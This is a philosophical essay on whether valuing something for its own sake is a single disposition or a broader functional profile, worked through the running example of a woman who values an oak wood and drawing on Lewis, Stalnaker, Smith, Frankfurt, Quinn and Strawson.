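# Valuing something for its own sake: one disposition or a whole functional profile

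## What valuing is, and what it means to have a disposition

Valuing is an attitude a person takes towards something, such as a friendship, a language or a stretch of coast. Unlike a passing wish, it tends to show in several parts of a person's life at once. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, give the example of a romantic partnership. Someone who values one will try to resolve tensions, be emotionally affected by the partner's good and bad fortune, and give the partner's needs extra weight when making decisions. Many philosophers accept that valuing brings such tendencies with it, but they disagree about whether valuing is one of these tendencies, the whole collection, or something in the mind that underlies them.

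Suppose Mara values an old oak wood near her town for its own sake. Every spring she gives money to the trust that protects it. She walks there often, and she was miserable for a week when a storm brought down two of the largest trees. When the council proposed a new road, she looked first at where it would run. Jahn and Beck give much the same list for a person who values nature: engaging with it, supporting policies that protect it, feeling sad at its destruction, and paying attention to its interests when deciding how to live. Which of these facts about Mara, if any, is her valuing the wood?

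### Valuing and being valuable

"Mara values the wood" is a claim about Mara, while "the wood is valuable" is a claim about the wood. The noun "values" covers both, so they are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other. A miser may value a hoard of worthless banknotes, and an undiscovered forest may be valuable although nobody values it.

Philosophers have often linked being good in itself with being valued for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), a line of writers from Franz Brentano to A. C. Ewing held, more or less, that a thing is good in itself if it is fitting to value it for its own sake. Even if they are right, the two still differ, since it may be fitting to value the wood for its own sake in a town where no one does.

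Valuing something also differs from believing that it is valuable. Kubala (2017) argues in *Valuing and Believing Valuable* that each can occur without the other. The first half of this claim, that people can believe something is valuable without valuing it, is hard to deny. A reader may judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature and never care about them. Valuing takes emotional and practical investment, which people have in limited supply, but they can judge any number of things to be valuable.

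The second half is more open to dispute. Kubala imagines Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time but lives in Munich during the 2008 European Cup. Rafael starts to follow the matches, is disappointed when Germany loses, and thinks his disappointment is appropriate. But he still says football is not a worthy pursuit when asked. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable. A critic can answer that Rafael has come to believe football is valuable without noticing, and Kubala replies that the only evidence for such a belief would be the same new feelings and habits. That reply shifts the burden of proof to the critic but does not rule out the hidden belief.

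A "dispositional theory of value" is a theory of what makes the wood valuable, although it sounds like a theory of what Mara is doing when she values it. In the 1989 symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*, by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, Smith describes a theory that analyses value in terms of a disposition to take a favourable attitude towards certain actions or outcomes under suitable conditions. Smith was concerned with moral rightness, while Lewis wanted an account of value in general. Lewis's contribution, reprinted as *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), offers the schema that something of the right category is a value if and only if we would tend to value it in ideal conditions.

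"Value" also appears in the schema as an unexplained verb. The first of five questions Lewis raises about the schema is what this favourable attitude is. The others are which things qualify, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily. As Kubala notes, Lewis also warned that an account of valuing as believing valuable threatens to be circular unless it explains what believing something valuable consists in. If to value the wood is to believe it valuable, then the wood is valuable just in case we would believe it valuable in ideal conditions, which uses "valuable" to explain what "valuable" means.

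### Valuing for its own sake

Mara's neighbour values the wood too, because he thinks it keeps his garden cool and raises the price of his house. If asked why he cares about the price, he would name something else, perhaps his retirement. He values the wood instrumentally. To value something instrumentally is to value it because one believes it serves something else. That belief can be false. If the wood actually lowers the price of the house, it has no instrumental value for him in that respect, but he still values it instrumentally.

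The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a chain of such questions to introduce the corresponding distinction between kinds of value. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. The chain has to end at something good in its own right, from which the earlier items derive their goodness. Mara's answers end at the wood. Her attitude is intrinsic valuing, which means valuing something for its own sake and not only for what it leads to, so she may also be glad that the wood soaks up flood water.

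Although her answers stop at the wood, she can still say what she values about it, such as the age of the oaks or the light under them in May. These are features of the wood, not further goals that it serves.

These features don't have to be internal to the wood, either. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen separate two ideas that writers on ethics had long conflated. Intrinsic value, in G. E. Moore's sense, depends only on a thing's internal properties. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, and it may depend on the thing's relations to the rest of the world. A wilderness may have final value because no human has touched it, and an original painting may have it because of its history with the artist. Mara may likewise value the wood for its own sake because it is the last of its kind in the county, which is partly a fact about other woods. Final value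 is the idea that matters for the attitude, so some writers prefer the term "final valuing".

Defining final and non-final valuing does not give a test for telling them apart. *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* reviews attempts to distinguish the two attitudes by the beliefs or emotional dispositions that go with them, and finds none satisfactory.

### Dispositions and conditionals

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Sugar, for example, tends to dissolve in water. Contact with water is the stimulus, and dissolving is the manifestation. A lump of sugar that never touches water is still soluble. Dispositions are puzzling because something can have one without ever doing anything that reveals it.

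The puzzle troubled philosophers in the early twentieth century who hoped to define every scientific term by what people can observe. Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule for things that someone has put into water: such a thing is soluble if and only if it dissolves. But the rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, leaves open whether the lump in the bowl is soluble. To cover the lump one needs a subjunctive conditional, a statement of what would happen if something were the case. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all took this step, and the result is the simple conditional analysis:

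> At time *t*, *x* is disposed to respond to stimulus *s* with *r* if and only if *x* would respond with *r* if *s* happened to it at *t*.

For an agent, the right-hand side becomes "if C held, the agent would do S". For example, if the trust wrote to Mara for money, she would give some. Jahn and Beck adopt a slightly looser version from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. In his version, the agent need only be likely to respond, and the response can be any state, so feelings and thoughts count as well as actions. If Mara heard chainsaws in the wood, for instance, she would probably be alarmed.

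Everyday words for dispositions rarely specify the stimulus or the manifestation. "Fragile" could mean that a thing breaks when struck, or also when twisted, and it is unclear whether splintering or the collapse of a house of cards counts. We have to settle such questions before we can ask what it is to have the disposition so described. "Values the wood" is much vaguer than "fragile", and Jahn and Beck concede that even people who agree that valuing consists in dispositions disagree about which ones.

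The simple analysis is false, or at least in serious trouble, for two reasons.

If you drop a box containing a fragile glass wrapped in packing material, the glass does not break. It is still fragile, so the disposition is present even though the conditional is false. The packing is a mask, meaning that it blocks the process by which the blow would break the glass but does not remove the fragility. Mara's disposition to give can be masked too. Suppose her bank has frozen her account this week. She would not give if the trust wrote today, but nobody would conclude that she had become less inclined to.

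The other trouble comes from C. B. Martin, who imagined a device connected to an electrical wire. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. Martin's wire is dead, but the device senses when a conductor is approaching and instantly makes the wire live. The conditional is therefore true, since current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the untouched wire is dead. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it, so the conditional is false even though the wire is live. Martin called the device an electro-fink, and "fink" is now the general name for anything that adds or removes a disposition just as the test for it begins. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that the reverse device could simply be a fast circuit-breaker.

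Finks are probably more common with people than with wires, since a request can change what someone cares about. Mara has a cousin who has never thought about the wood. A letter from the trust, with photographs, would immediately make him care about it, and he would send a cheque. So "If the trust asked, he would give" is true of him today, even though he does not now value the wood.

*Finkish Dispositions* contains the best-known repair. On Lewis's analysis, a thing has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property, the causal basis, that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response if the stimulus came and the thing kept that property for long enough. Together, the stimulus and the property would also have to be the complete cause, so far as the thing's own properties go. The live wire on the circuit-breaker now counts as live, because current would flow if the wire kept the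 property that makes it conduct. The dead wire doesn't count as live, because it has no such property.

The repaired analysis seems to misclassify masked cases such as the wrapped glass, which keeps its molecular structure throughout the fall and still does not break. Lewis answers by specifying the stimulus so that it excludes the interference. Just as a poison is a substance that tends to kill if someone swallows it *without the antidote*, the glass tends to break if something strikes it without the packing. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by handling finks in this way too.

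This has drawbacks. Lewis's case against the simple analysis assumed that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the answer about masks is hard to reconcile with that assumption, because an unwrapped duplicate of the glass surely does have the plain disposition to break when struck. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* raises a different objection. Nobody can list every possible interference in advance, and a general clause saying that nothing interferes comes close to defining a fragile thing as one that breaks unless something stops it from being fragile.

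Jahn and Beck know of these difficulties but still use the simple analysis when they define valuing by dispositions, because it ties what people value closely to how they act and feel. Suppose a long illness leaves Mara unable to visit the wood, give to the trust, or feel much about either. On the simple analysis, she has lost the dispositions, at least as conditionals such as "if the trust asked, she would give" describe them. Someone who accepts that dispositions can be masked can say that she still has them but the illness keeps them from showing.

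### One question, three answers

Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* deliberately leaves open whether a disposition is the same thing as its causal basis. David Armstrong held that it is, so that the fragility of a glass is its structure. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson instead identified a disposition with the property of having some basis or other, which a glass and a china cup can share even if their structures differ. Something in Mara's brain presumably underlies her giving and her grief, and there is a similar question about whether her valuing is that inner state or the pattern it produces.

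On the one-disposition account, Mara values the wood for its own sake if she has a single tendency, usually a tendency to act, such as a disposition to do what will keep it standing. Jahn and Beck call accounts of this form "thin" dispositionalism, and they have in mind the view that to desire something is just to be disposed to act in a particular way. They contrast it with "thick" dispositionalism, which defines an attitude by a large set of dispositions, and they find only the thick form plausible for valuing. Thick dispositionalism is one version of the profile account, on which Mara values the wood if she fits, closely enough, a long list of conditionals about what she would do, feel and think in various situations. On the representational account, her valuing is an inner state that represents the wood as valuable, or as something to preserve, and this state causes her dispositions.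 Jahn and Beck build their main argument on the contrast between this view and the thick one. They also note that a thin theorist can arrive at a representational account by identifying the single disposition's causal basis with a state that represents its object.

All three accounts can agree about Mara when she is in good health. They differ on people who are like her in only one respect, such as a man who sends the trust the same sum every spring but feels nothing when the oaks come down.

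## The case for identifying a value with one disposition

On the one-disposition account, the man who sends the trust the same sum every spring may value the wood as much as Mara does, even though he feels nothing when the oaks come down. He counts as valuing it because he acts to keep it standing and would look for another way to do so if the trust closed.

Philosophers who identify a value with one disposition have mostly written about desire. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in the *Introduction* to a collection on the nature of desire, describe the claim that desires are states that motivate as the main dogma of the subject. They find it in many writers since Hume, including Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith, but complain that its holders rarely defend it in detail, so the case for it has to draw on several authors. To become a theory of valuing, the claim also needs the premise that to value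 something for its own sake is simply to desire it for its own sake. Most of the arguments below support the theory of desire, and this extra premise is the weaker part of the case.

### Stalnaker's formula

People can want something without trying to get it, contrary to the crudest theory of desire, which equates the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of Janet, who suddenly craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and can't face going to the shop. She isn't trying to get a mango. She is only disposed to get one, and would if it were less trouble.

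In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker gave a version of the dispositional theory that also mentions the agent's beliefs. In slightly different words:

> An agent wants *p* if and only if the agent is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring *p* about if the agent's beliefs were true.

Here *p* is a state of affairs, such as "the wood survives" in Mara's case. The formula needs beliefs because what people want can differ from what their actions bring about. If the trust's treasurer has been pocketing the donations, Mara's cheques do nothing for the wood, but she still wants it to survive, because the cheques would help if her beliefs about the trust were true. Conversely, a farmer's fence may happen to keep deer away from the oak saplings, but this doesn't show that he wants the wood to survive, since nothing he believes connects the fence with the saplings.

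The formula is immediately appealing. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), a blog post on a paper by Graham Oddie, quotes it. The blogger at first agreed with the formula, then took up a counterexample from Oddie's paper.

### How many dispositions Smith's version contains

Smith reached a similar view through the metaphor of "direction of fit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains it by comparing beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. A belief is true if the world is as the person believes, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person desires. A mismatch is the fault of the belief in the first case and, so to speak, of the world in the second.

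Smith replaced the metaphor with tendencies. In the passage Bromwich quotes, he says that a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person perceives that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to persist and disposes the person to make *p* true. If Mara walks round a bend and finds a row of stumps, she stops believing that the wood is intact but still wants it to be, and she phones the council.

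This definition already contains two dispositions, the desire's tendency to last and Mara's tendency to act. The second also seems to consist of many dispositions. In his lecture notes *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Holton (2009) says that for Smith, the functional role of a desire is "a bunch of dispositions" to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. Mara is disposed to write to the council if she thinks letters work, to stand in front of the diggers if she thinks that works, and so on.

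A defender of the one-disposition account can deal with both complications. The tendency to last is the more doubtful part of the definition. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, points to desires that fade once people see that they will go unmet. One of his examples comes from Amartya Sen, who reported that Indian women rated their health better than men did although they were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women had grown content with poor health because they knew that care was harder for them to get. Smith could answer that a tendency to last may be present even when something blocks it, just as sugar is still soluble when the water around it is already saturated. But Stalnaker's formula doesn't mention lasting, so the account can do without it. The various dispositions to act are all dispositions to do what would save the wood if Mara's beliefs were true. That is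 a reason to count them as a single disposition that shows itself in many ways, just as fragility may show itself in cracking or in shattering.

Smith's later work is harder to reconcile with the one-disposition account. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) writes of the "affective and motivational dispositions constitutive of intrinsic desire". People with an intrinsic desire that *p* are disposed to act when they think they can bring *p* about, and also to be pleased when they imagine *p*, because of what *p* is like in itself. Being pleased is not a way of bringing anything about, so it can't be a manifestation of the disposition to act. Smith also treats the link between the two dispositions as a demand of coherence, which suggests that an incoherent person could have only one of them. On this view a desire consists of at least two dispositions, and Stalnaker's account is the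 pure form of the one-disposition view.

### What the account explains

If someone asks why Mara wrote a cheque, the natural answer is that she wants the wood to survive and believes that the trust protects it. Alvarez's *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action* describes the most common philosophical account of such answers, on which a desire explains an action the way any disposition explains its manifestation. On this account, Mara gave because she was disposed to do what would save the wood, just as a glass breaks because it is fragile. If valuing is that disposition, we can explain how values move people to act.

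Rival accounts have to supply the connection between valuing something and being disposed to act. In the 1989 symposium with Lewis, Smith asked what deliberation would be like if a person could judge an option desirable and coherently add "but so what?" Such judgements would never lead anyone to act. Adding a separate desire to do whatever is desirable doesn't help, because one can then ask how that desire is connected with deliberating. Smith concluded that there must be some necessary connection between judging an option desirable and wanting it, although exhaustion, illness or despair can break it. His argument concerns evaluative judgement, but it applies with at least as much force to valuing. It makes it likely that valuing brings a disposition to act, but it doesn't show that valuing consists only of that disposition. A profile theorist, who includes the same disposition in a longer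 list, can accept every step.

The one-disposition theorist therefore needs a reason to keep the list short, and the usual one is economy. Sinhababu defends the claim that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and no other mental states. If that pair can explain everything Mara does for the wood, a further state of "caring" would explain nothing more about her actions. Smith argues that no state could be both a belief and a desire, because a single state can't have both directions of fit. Holton finds that argument muddled and thinks Smith is left with Ockham's razor, on the grounds that such states would explain nothing extra. Holton also doubts that a belief and a desire are always enough for action, because intentions seem to move people too, and people control their intentions in a way that they don't control their desires. Even if economy justifies a short list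 for explaining action, Mara's misery after the storm was not an action, so a theory can leave it out only if misery of that kind is not part of valuing.

The account also applies to very different creatures. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, remarks that the belief-and-desire picture of action identifies desire by its role in producing action, not by a particular feeling. Holton reports Smith's argument that desires in general need not feel like anything. Even hunger can seem to vanish when a person is distracted. Stalnaker's formula doesn't refer to neurons or feelings, so an octopus, or an intelligent animal without a brain like ours, could satisfy it. An observer could learn what such a creature wants by watching how it acts in different circumstances. Critics reply that the formula is too broad, although Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some of their assumptions.

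Identifying values with dispositions also helps explain how people can hold values that conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is thirsty and knows where the drinks are but stays on the sofa, presumably because some other desire is stronger. Similarly, suppose Mara votes for the new road because it would bring an ambulance to her father ten minutes sooner. She still values the wood. Her disposition to protect it is outweighed by a stronger one, but it may still show when she asks the council to move the route fifty metres east. By contrast, someone who notices that two of their beliefs contradict each other has to give one up.

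This explanation works only if someone can have a disposition without acting on it when the occasion comes. The conditional "if there were a vote on the road, Mara would vote to save the wood" is false. So the one-disposition theorist can't rely on the simple conditional analysis and has to say either that Mara's concern for her father masks the disposition, or that Stalnaker's "tend" and "disposed" allow for competing concerns.

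### Measuring a value by choices

If valuing is a disposition to act, then how much a person values something should depend on what they would give up for it, and their choices show that. Holton connects this idea with revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that people's actions reveal their preferences, and with behaviourist psychologists' aim of defining mental terms by what they could observe. If Mara gives the trust £500 that she could have spent on a holiday, she reveals which she prefers.

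Choices of this kind rank options but don't show how strongly an agent prefers one to another, and decision theorists want to know both. *Desire Beyond Belief*, a discussion of Lewis's work on belief and desire, explains that decision theorists represent a rational agent's beliefs by a probability function and the agent's desires by a value function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. One way to find these numbers is the standard gamble, and choice tests on AI models use related methods.

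Suppose that three things could happen to the valley where Mara's wood stands. In her best outcome the council protects the whole valley, which scores 1. In her worst, it builds over everything, which scores 0. In between, it saves the wood and builds over the rest. Mara can have the middle outcome for certain, or she can back a bill that will protect the whole valley if it passes and lose everything if it fails. If the bill has a 90% chance she backs it, and if it has a 50% chance she takes the wood. At 70% she is indifferent. Her value for the sure thing must then equal her expected value for the gamble:

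> *u*(wood) = 0.7 × *u*(best) + 0.3 × *u*(worst) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The 0.7 is the position of keeping the wood without the rest of the valley on a scale between two other outcomes. The scores of those two end points are arbitrary, like the number a thermometer gives to the freezing point of water. If Mara's worst outcome scored 50 and her best 100, the wood would score 85, and nothing about her would be different. So it makes no sense to say that she values one outcome twice as much as another because its score is twice as high. But the gaps between scores can be compared, because their ratios are the same on both scales. The step from losing everything to keeping the wood is 7/3 as large as the step from keeping the wood to keeping the valley.

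The score also depends on which outcomes are being compared. Suppose the council adds a still better possibility, protecting every old wood in the county, and Mara is indifferent between the valley for certain and a gamble with equal chances of this new outcome and the same worst outcome. On the new scale the valley scores 0.5 and the wood 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, though she cares no less about the wood than before. For the same reason, equal scores of 0.7 for Mara and her neighbour don't show that they care equally.

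Inferring how much Mara values the wood from the gambles she would accept requires many assumptions about her. She must be able to rank the outcomes consistently. Her preference between two prospects must stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. There must also be some probability at which she is indifferent between the gamble and the sure thing. Someone who regards the wood as sacred and would refuse any risk to it, however small, has no score on this scale, though that person may value the wood more than anyone. Mara must also believe the stated odds. If she suspects that the council has fixed the vote, her refusal of a gamble may reflect distrust more than how much she values the wood. If she dislikes gambling itself, she will demand better odds before giving up the sure thing, which raises the wood's score.

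Even when all of this holds, we cannot infer her reasons from the number, because a neighbour who is thinking of his house price could make exactly the same choices.

### Wanting what one does not value

Addiction is the best-known obstacle to moving from a theory of desire to a theory of valuing. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, write that addicts may relapse even when they see their drug as nasty, damaging and worthless in every respect. Relapse often comes long after withdrawal is over, so fear of withdrawal need not be the reason. They may still want the drug, perhaps more intensely than most people ever want anything. Flanagan, in *What is it like to be an addict*, describes this from his own experience. He sincerely told his family and the professionals treating him that he wanted not to use, but he used again and again.

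An addict who crosses town to find a dealer wants the drug, according to Stalnaker's formula. If valuing is wanting, he also values it, and the drug might score very high in a standard gamble. Most people would say he wants the drug but does not value it.

David Lewis drew the same conclusion from this kind of case. The first question about his schema was what the attitude of valuing is, and he answered that to value something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful addict desires his high, but he doesn't desire to desire it and would love to be rid of the craving. He desires to desire an ordinary, sober state of mind, which doesn't attract him at the moment. So he values sobriety and not the high, even though the high is what he wants. Harry Frankfurt had made the unwilling addict famous in a 1971 paper on freedom of the will, which describes a conflict between the addict's first-order desire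 for the drug and his second-order desire that this desire should not win. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith treats the evaluative attitude as a belief, whereas Lewis needs only desire. On Smith's view, as Holton summarises it, to judge an action good is to believe that one would desire it if one were fully rational.

Is valuing still a single state on Lewis's proposal? Formally it is. Putting Stalnaker's account of wanting into Lewis's account of valuing gives:

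An agent values *p* if and only if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make it want *p* if its beliefs were true.

This is still one disposition, but a different one. It leads the addict to book a place at a clinic or delete the dealer's number. It would lead Mara to keep up her walks if she noticed herself losing interest in the wood. It would not lead her to write a cheque, which takes an ordinary first-order desire for the wood to survive. So valuing no longer explains by itself why people act for the things they value, which was the account's main attraction. Requiring both desires would restore the explanation, but then valuing is two dispositions, and the addict no longer counts as valuing sobriety.

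Other advantages become weaker as well. A dog wants its dinner but presumably has no desires about its desires, so on this account it values nothing. Some philosophers will accept that, but they can no longer say that the account covers every creature that acts. Measuring Mara's values would also require offering her choices about what she will want, not only about what happens to the valley.

The second-order desire must also be held for its own sake. Mara's cousin might want to care about the wood merely because his caring would please her, and he wouldn't thereby value the wood. But an addict's desire to be rid of his craving seems to depend heavily on his other desires, such as his desire for health. The philosophy blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) discusses this puzzle. If concern for health merely caused the second-order desire at some point, the addict would keep that desire even if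 he later stopped caring about his health, which sounds wrong. The blogger suggests that the desire is implicitly conditional on the others, which sustain it without making it a mere means. If so, the addict's valuing can still be one state, but it lasts only as long as the desires that sustain it.

### When the second-order desire is unwelcome

Suppose Ivan grew up in a family that worshipped ambition. He doesn't want a promotion, but he wants to want one, and he buys books on how to become more driven. He also regrets this second-order desire, which he attributes to his father, and would be glad to lose it. By Lewis's definition Ivan values promotion, yet he seems to regard his second-order desire much as the addict regards his craving. His sister has the same second-order desire but doesn't care whether she keeps it. In 1975 Gary Watson made the general objection to Frankfurt that second-order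 desires are just more desires, and that being second-order doesn't make them any more the person's own.

Requiring a third-order desire in favour of the second doesn't help, since a person can regret that one too. According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Frankfurt later required that the person be satisfied with the higher-order desire, meaning that they have no aversion of any higher order to it. This avoids the regress because satisfaction is the absence of an aversion, so it doesn't require an endless series of further desires. Frankfurt's aim was to explain what makes a desire the agent's own, but some philosophers have used the idea to explain valuing.

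Ivan is not satisfied in this sense, so he does not value promotion. His sister does value it, because she has no aversion to her second-order desire and is therefore satisfied. A defender should accept this result, though it may seem strange. Mara has probably never asked herself whether she is glad to want to love the wood, and if that kind of indifference disqualified a value, hardly anyone would have any.

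Lewis's defenders could also refuse to add the condition. If valuing is desiring to desire, then Ivan regrets one of his values, and people do sometimes wish they valued different things. This reply keeps valuing a single state, but it undercuts the reason for moving to second-order desires. The addict's hostility to his craving was supposed to show that the craving was not a value, so the defender must explain why Ivan's hostility to his second-order desire does not show the same about that desire.

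Frankfurt's condition is the better reply because it treats the two cases alike. But it means a disposition is not a value by itself. Although Ivan and his sister have the same second-order desire, only one of them values promotion, because of what else is in Ivan's mind.

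## Cases that one disposition cannot handle, and the replies

On Frankfurt's condition, Ivan's wish to be ambitious is not one of his values, because he would be glad to lose it. Warren Quinn described a man with a simpler disposition, which doesn't seem to be a value even though he has nothing against it. Whenever he sees a radio that is off, he is disposed to turn it on. He doesn't want to hear anything, and he sees no point in having the radios on.

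### Acting without valuing

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add details to show that the man's behaviour is not a mere reflex. His actions depend on his beliefs and his other desires. He will go into a room if he thinks there are radios in it, but not if he thinks they are wired to explosives. So he satisfies Stalnaker's formula, since he is disposed to act in ways that would tend to get radios turned on if his beliefs were true. His disposition also serves no further end. If valuing is just wanting, and wanting is just being disposed to act, he values radios' being on for its own sake, as Mara values the wood.

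Quinn himself argued only that the man's state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, and he was unsure whether to call the state a desire. Smithies and Weiss go further and claim that a basic desire, one not based on another belief or desire, always gives a person at least a weak reason to act on it. The radio man has no such reason, so he has no basic desire. To show that he has no reason, they ask what he could sensibly conclude if he thought about his behaviour. He would notice that he doesn't enjoy turning on radios, that it helps no one, and that having done it many times before doesn't count in its favour.

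A follower of Stalnaker can answer that some desires give people no reason to act. Smithies and Weiss reply that our everyday idea of desire includes its role in justifying actions as well as causing them, but someone who wants a theory of what moves people to act may not care about justification. The answer is much less convincing for valuing. A man who sees nothing good in the radios being on, doesn't enjoy them, and wouldn't miss the urge if it went away does not value their being on in any ordinary sense. So the case is stronger evidence against the premise that valuing is simply desiring than against the formula for desire.

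Philosophers disagree about what the radio man lacks. Quinn thought it was the belief that turning on radios is good in some way. Smith thinks it is liking, because the man would not like the world to be the way he is disposed to make it. Smithies and Weiss think he lacks any tendency to feel drawn to the prospect. Feeling drawn to something is different from liking it, because people can look forward to retirement and then find it dull, or dread a party and then enjoy it. Smithies and Weiss reject Quinn's suggestion because a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it can't form beliefs about what is good.

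Smithies and Weiss replace the disposition to act instead of adding a second ingredient to it. On their theory, a basic desire is a feeling of attraction or aversion, or a disposition to have such feelings, and action is only its usual effect. This is still a one-disposition account, but the disposition is to feel rather than to act. In an example they adapt from Lewis, a madman's feelings of attraction drive him away from things and his aversions drive him towards them. They say that his desires match his feelings. Now suppose that a man feels drawn to the oak wood whenever he thinks of it, but is disposed only to cut it down. If valuing is wanting, and wanting is being disposed to feel attraction, he values the wood. That seems hardly better than saying that the radio man values radios.

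In an example from Dennis Stampe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and her nerves then dispose her to serve that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault, but she doesn't want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau can exclude this case because they hold that a desire must have the biological function of producing action, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. A belief that one is about to double-fault does not have the function of causing double faults. Whether their condition also excludes the radio man depends on how he acquired his disposition, which Quinn does not tell us.

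### Valuing without acting

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have thoughts, feelings and desires, but no disposition to behave in any way. One of them might long for snow, be delighted when it falls and dread the thaw. If such a creature is possible, it seems to value snow without being disposed to do anything about it. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker hold that desire is a disposition to act. According to the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), this counterexample seems to have particularly bothered them.

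The obvious reply is that the Watcher would act if it could. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, explains why Strawson rejects it. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals that make up his body has no such disposition, although it would applaud if someone first assembled it into a person just like him. The conditions that trigger a disposition therefore can't include turning the thing into an agent. A paralysed person can still have dispositions under this restriction, since they are still an agent. Milligan notes that paralysis is frustrating partly because the person has dispositions that do not lead to action. The Watchers were never agents, so they have no dispositions to act that their immobility could block.

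A Watcher, then, is at most disposed to acquire a disposition to act. Milligan cites Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) for the view that the difference between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one is a quibble. Milligan disagrees, because we rely on this difference when we judge people's characters. Someone with a disposition to murder is corrupt, while someone who could acquire one is at worst morally weak. The same distinction applies to valuing. Mara's cousin would begin to care about the wood if a letter with photographs arrived, so he is disposed to acquire a disposition to give, but he does not yet value the wood.

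The description of the Watchers contains no obvious contradiction. A defender can still deny that they are possible, but a defender who insists that a creature that cannot act cannot want anything is assuming the theory in question. Strawson also thought that brain injuries might leave actual people with feelings but no dispositions to act.

In other examples, ordinary people want things that no action could bring about. The encyclopedia's examples include wanting pi to be a rational number, wanting never to have been born, and wanting a committee to decide in one's favour whatever one does. Milligan calls such desires helpless, and calls some of them whimsical too, meaning that the agent sees no intrinsic value in the matter and doesn't think a good life depends on it. One example is wanting the sun to shine on some remote future date.

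A critic may say that a whimsical desire is only an idle wish. Milligan replies that such a desire can be serious because of something else the person cares about. For example, a man's best friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a substance on a distant planet, is H2O. The man wants his friend to be right, so if he understands the paper, he also wants Torter to be H2O, perhaps very much. He can do nothing about it, and he need not even be frustrated, since he has no interest of his own in Torter.

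This is a good case against Stalnaker's formula, but a weaker one against a theory of valuing something for its own sake. The man wants Torter to be H2O for his friend's sake. He values the friend, or how the friend's life goes, for its own sake, and he is presumably disposed to do a great deal for the friend. Besides, if he regarded the composition of Torter as valuable in itself, his desire would not be whimsical by Milligan's definition.

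A widow's grief is a better test. She wants her husband back but knows that nothing will bring him back. Milligan thinks that desires of this kind probably always come with dispositions to act, but in ways that do not help to fulfil them. She may set his place at the table, for instance. This is not the kind of disposition that Stalnaker's formula requires, because she doesn't believe that setting his place will bring him back.

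A defender can reply that the agent would do almost anything if she thought it would work. The encyclopedia cites a similar reply by David Wall, that even impossible desires come with dispositions to act, although reasonable people are unlikely to act on them. Milligan objects that this makes the triggering conditions too broad. Gandhi would perhaps have tried to commit murders if he had come to believe that murder was desirable, but he was not disposed to murder. Milligan therefore excludes from the triggering conditions any changes in the agent's beliefs about what is desirable or what would bring about a desired outcome.

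The Gandhi example supports only the first exclusion. Suppose Mara has always thought petitions useless, then learns that one saved a wood in the next county, and signs the next one she sees. It is natural to say that she was already disposed to do whatever she thought would save the wood, and that the news gave her a new way to act on that disposition. On Milligan's second rule, she was only disposed to acquire a disposition to sign. A defender can reject that rule and keep the widow's disposition. This answers the cases of helpless desire, but the Weather Watchers are harder to answer because no change in a Watcher's beliefs would enable it to try.

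### Hiding a value

Hilary Putnam introduced the super-spartans in 1965 as an objection to logical behaviourism, the view that to be in a mental state such as pain is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways. The adults in this community can act, but they have learned to suppress every wince and groan. They may mention that they are in pain, but only in pleasant voices. In a more extreme version, they no longer even talk about it. In both versions, they feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone does.

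People could hide what they value in the same way. In a town where everyone thinks it shameful to love a place, a woman might love the wood as much as Mara does but give nothing to the trust and vote for the road. Her neighbours would have no reason to suspect that she loves it.

Schwitzgebel, whose own dispositional theory covers belief and other attitudes but not pain, does not think that super-spartans refute such theories. He imagines a planet with only one patch of water, where the inhabitants, determined to keep it pure, use membranes and radiation to stop anything from dissolving in it. Sugar is still soluble there, because calling it soluble means that it dissolves in water other things being equal, and on this planet they are not equal. Likewise, the super-spartans' desire not to show pain counteracts pain's usual effects. Such exceptions are common. A falling leaf, for example,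 does not accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, as dropped objects normally do.

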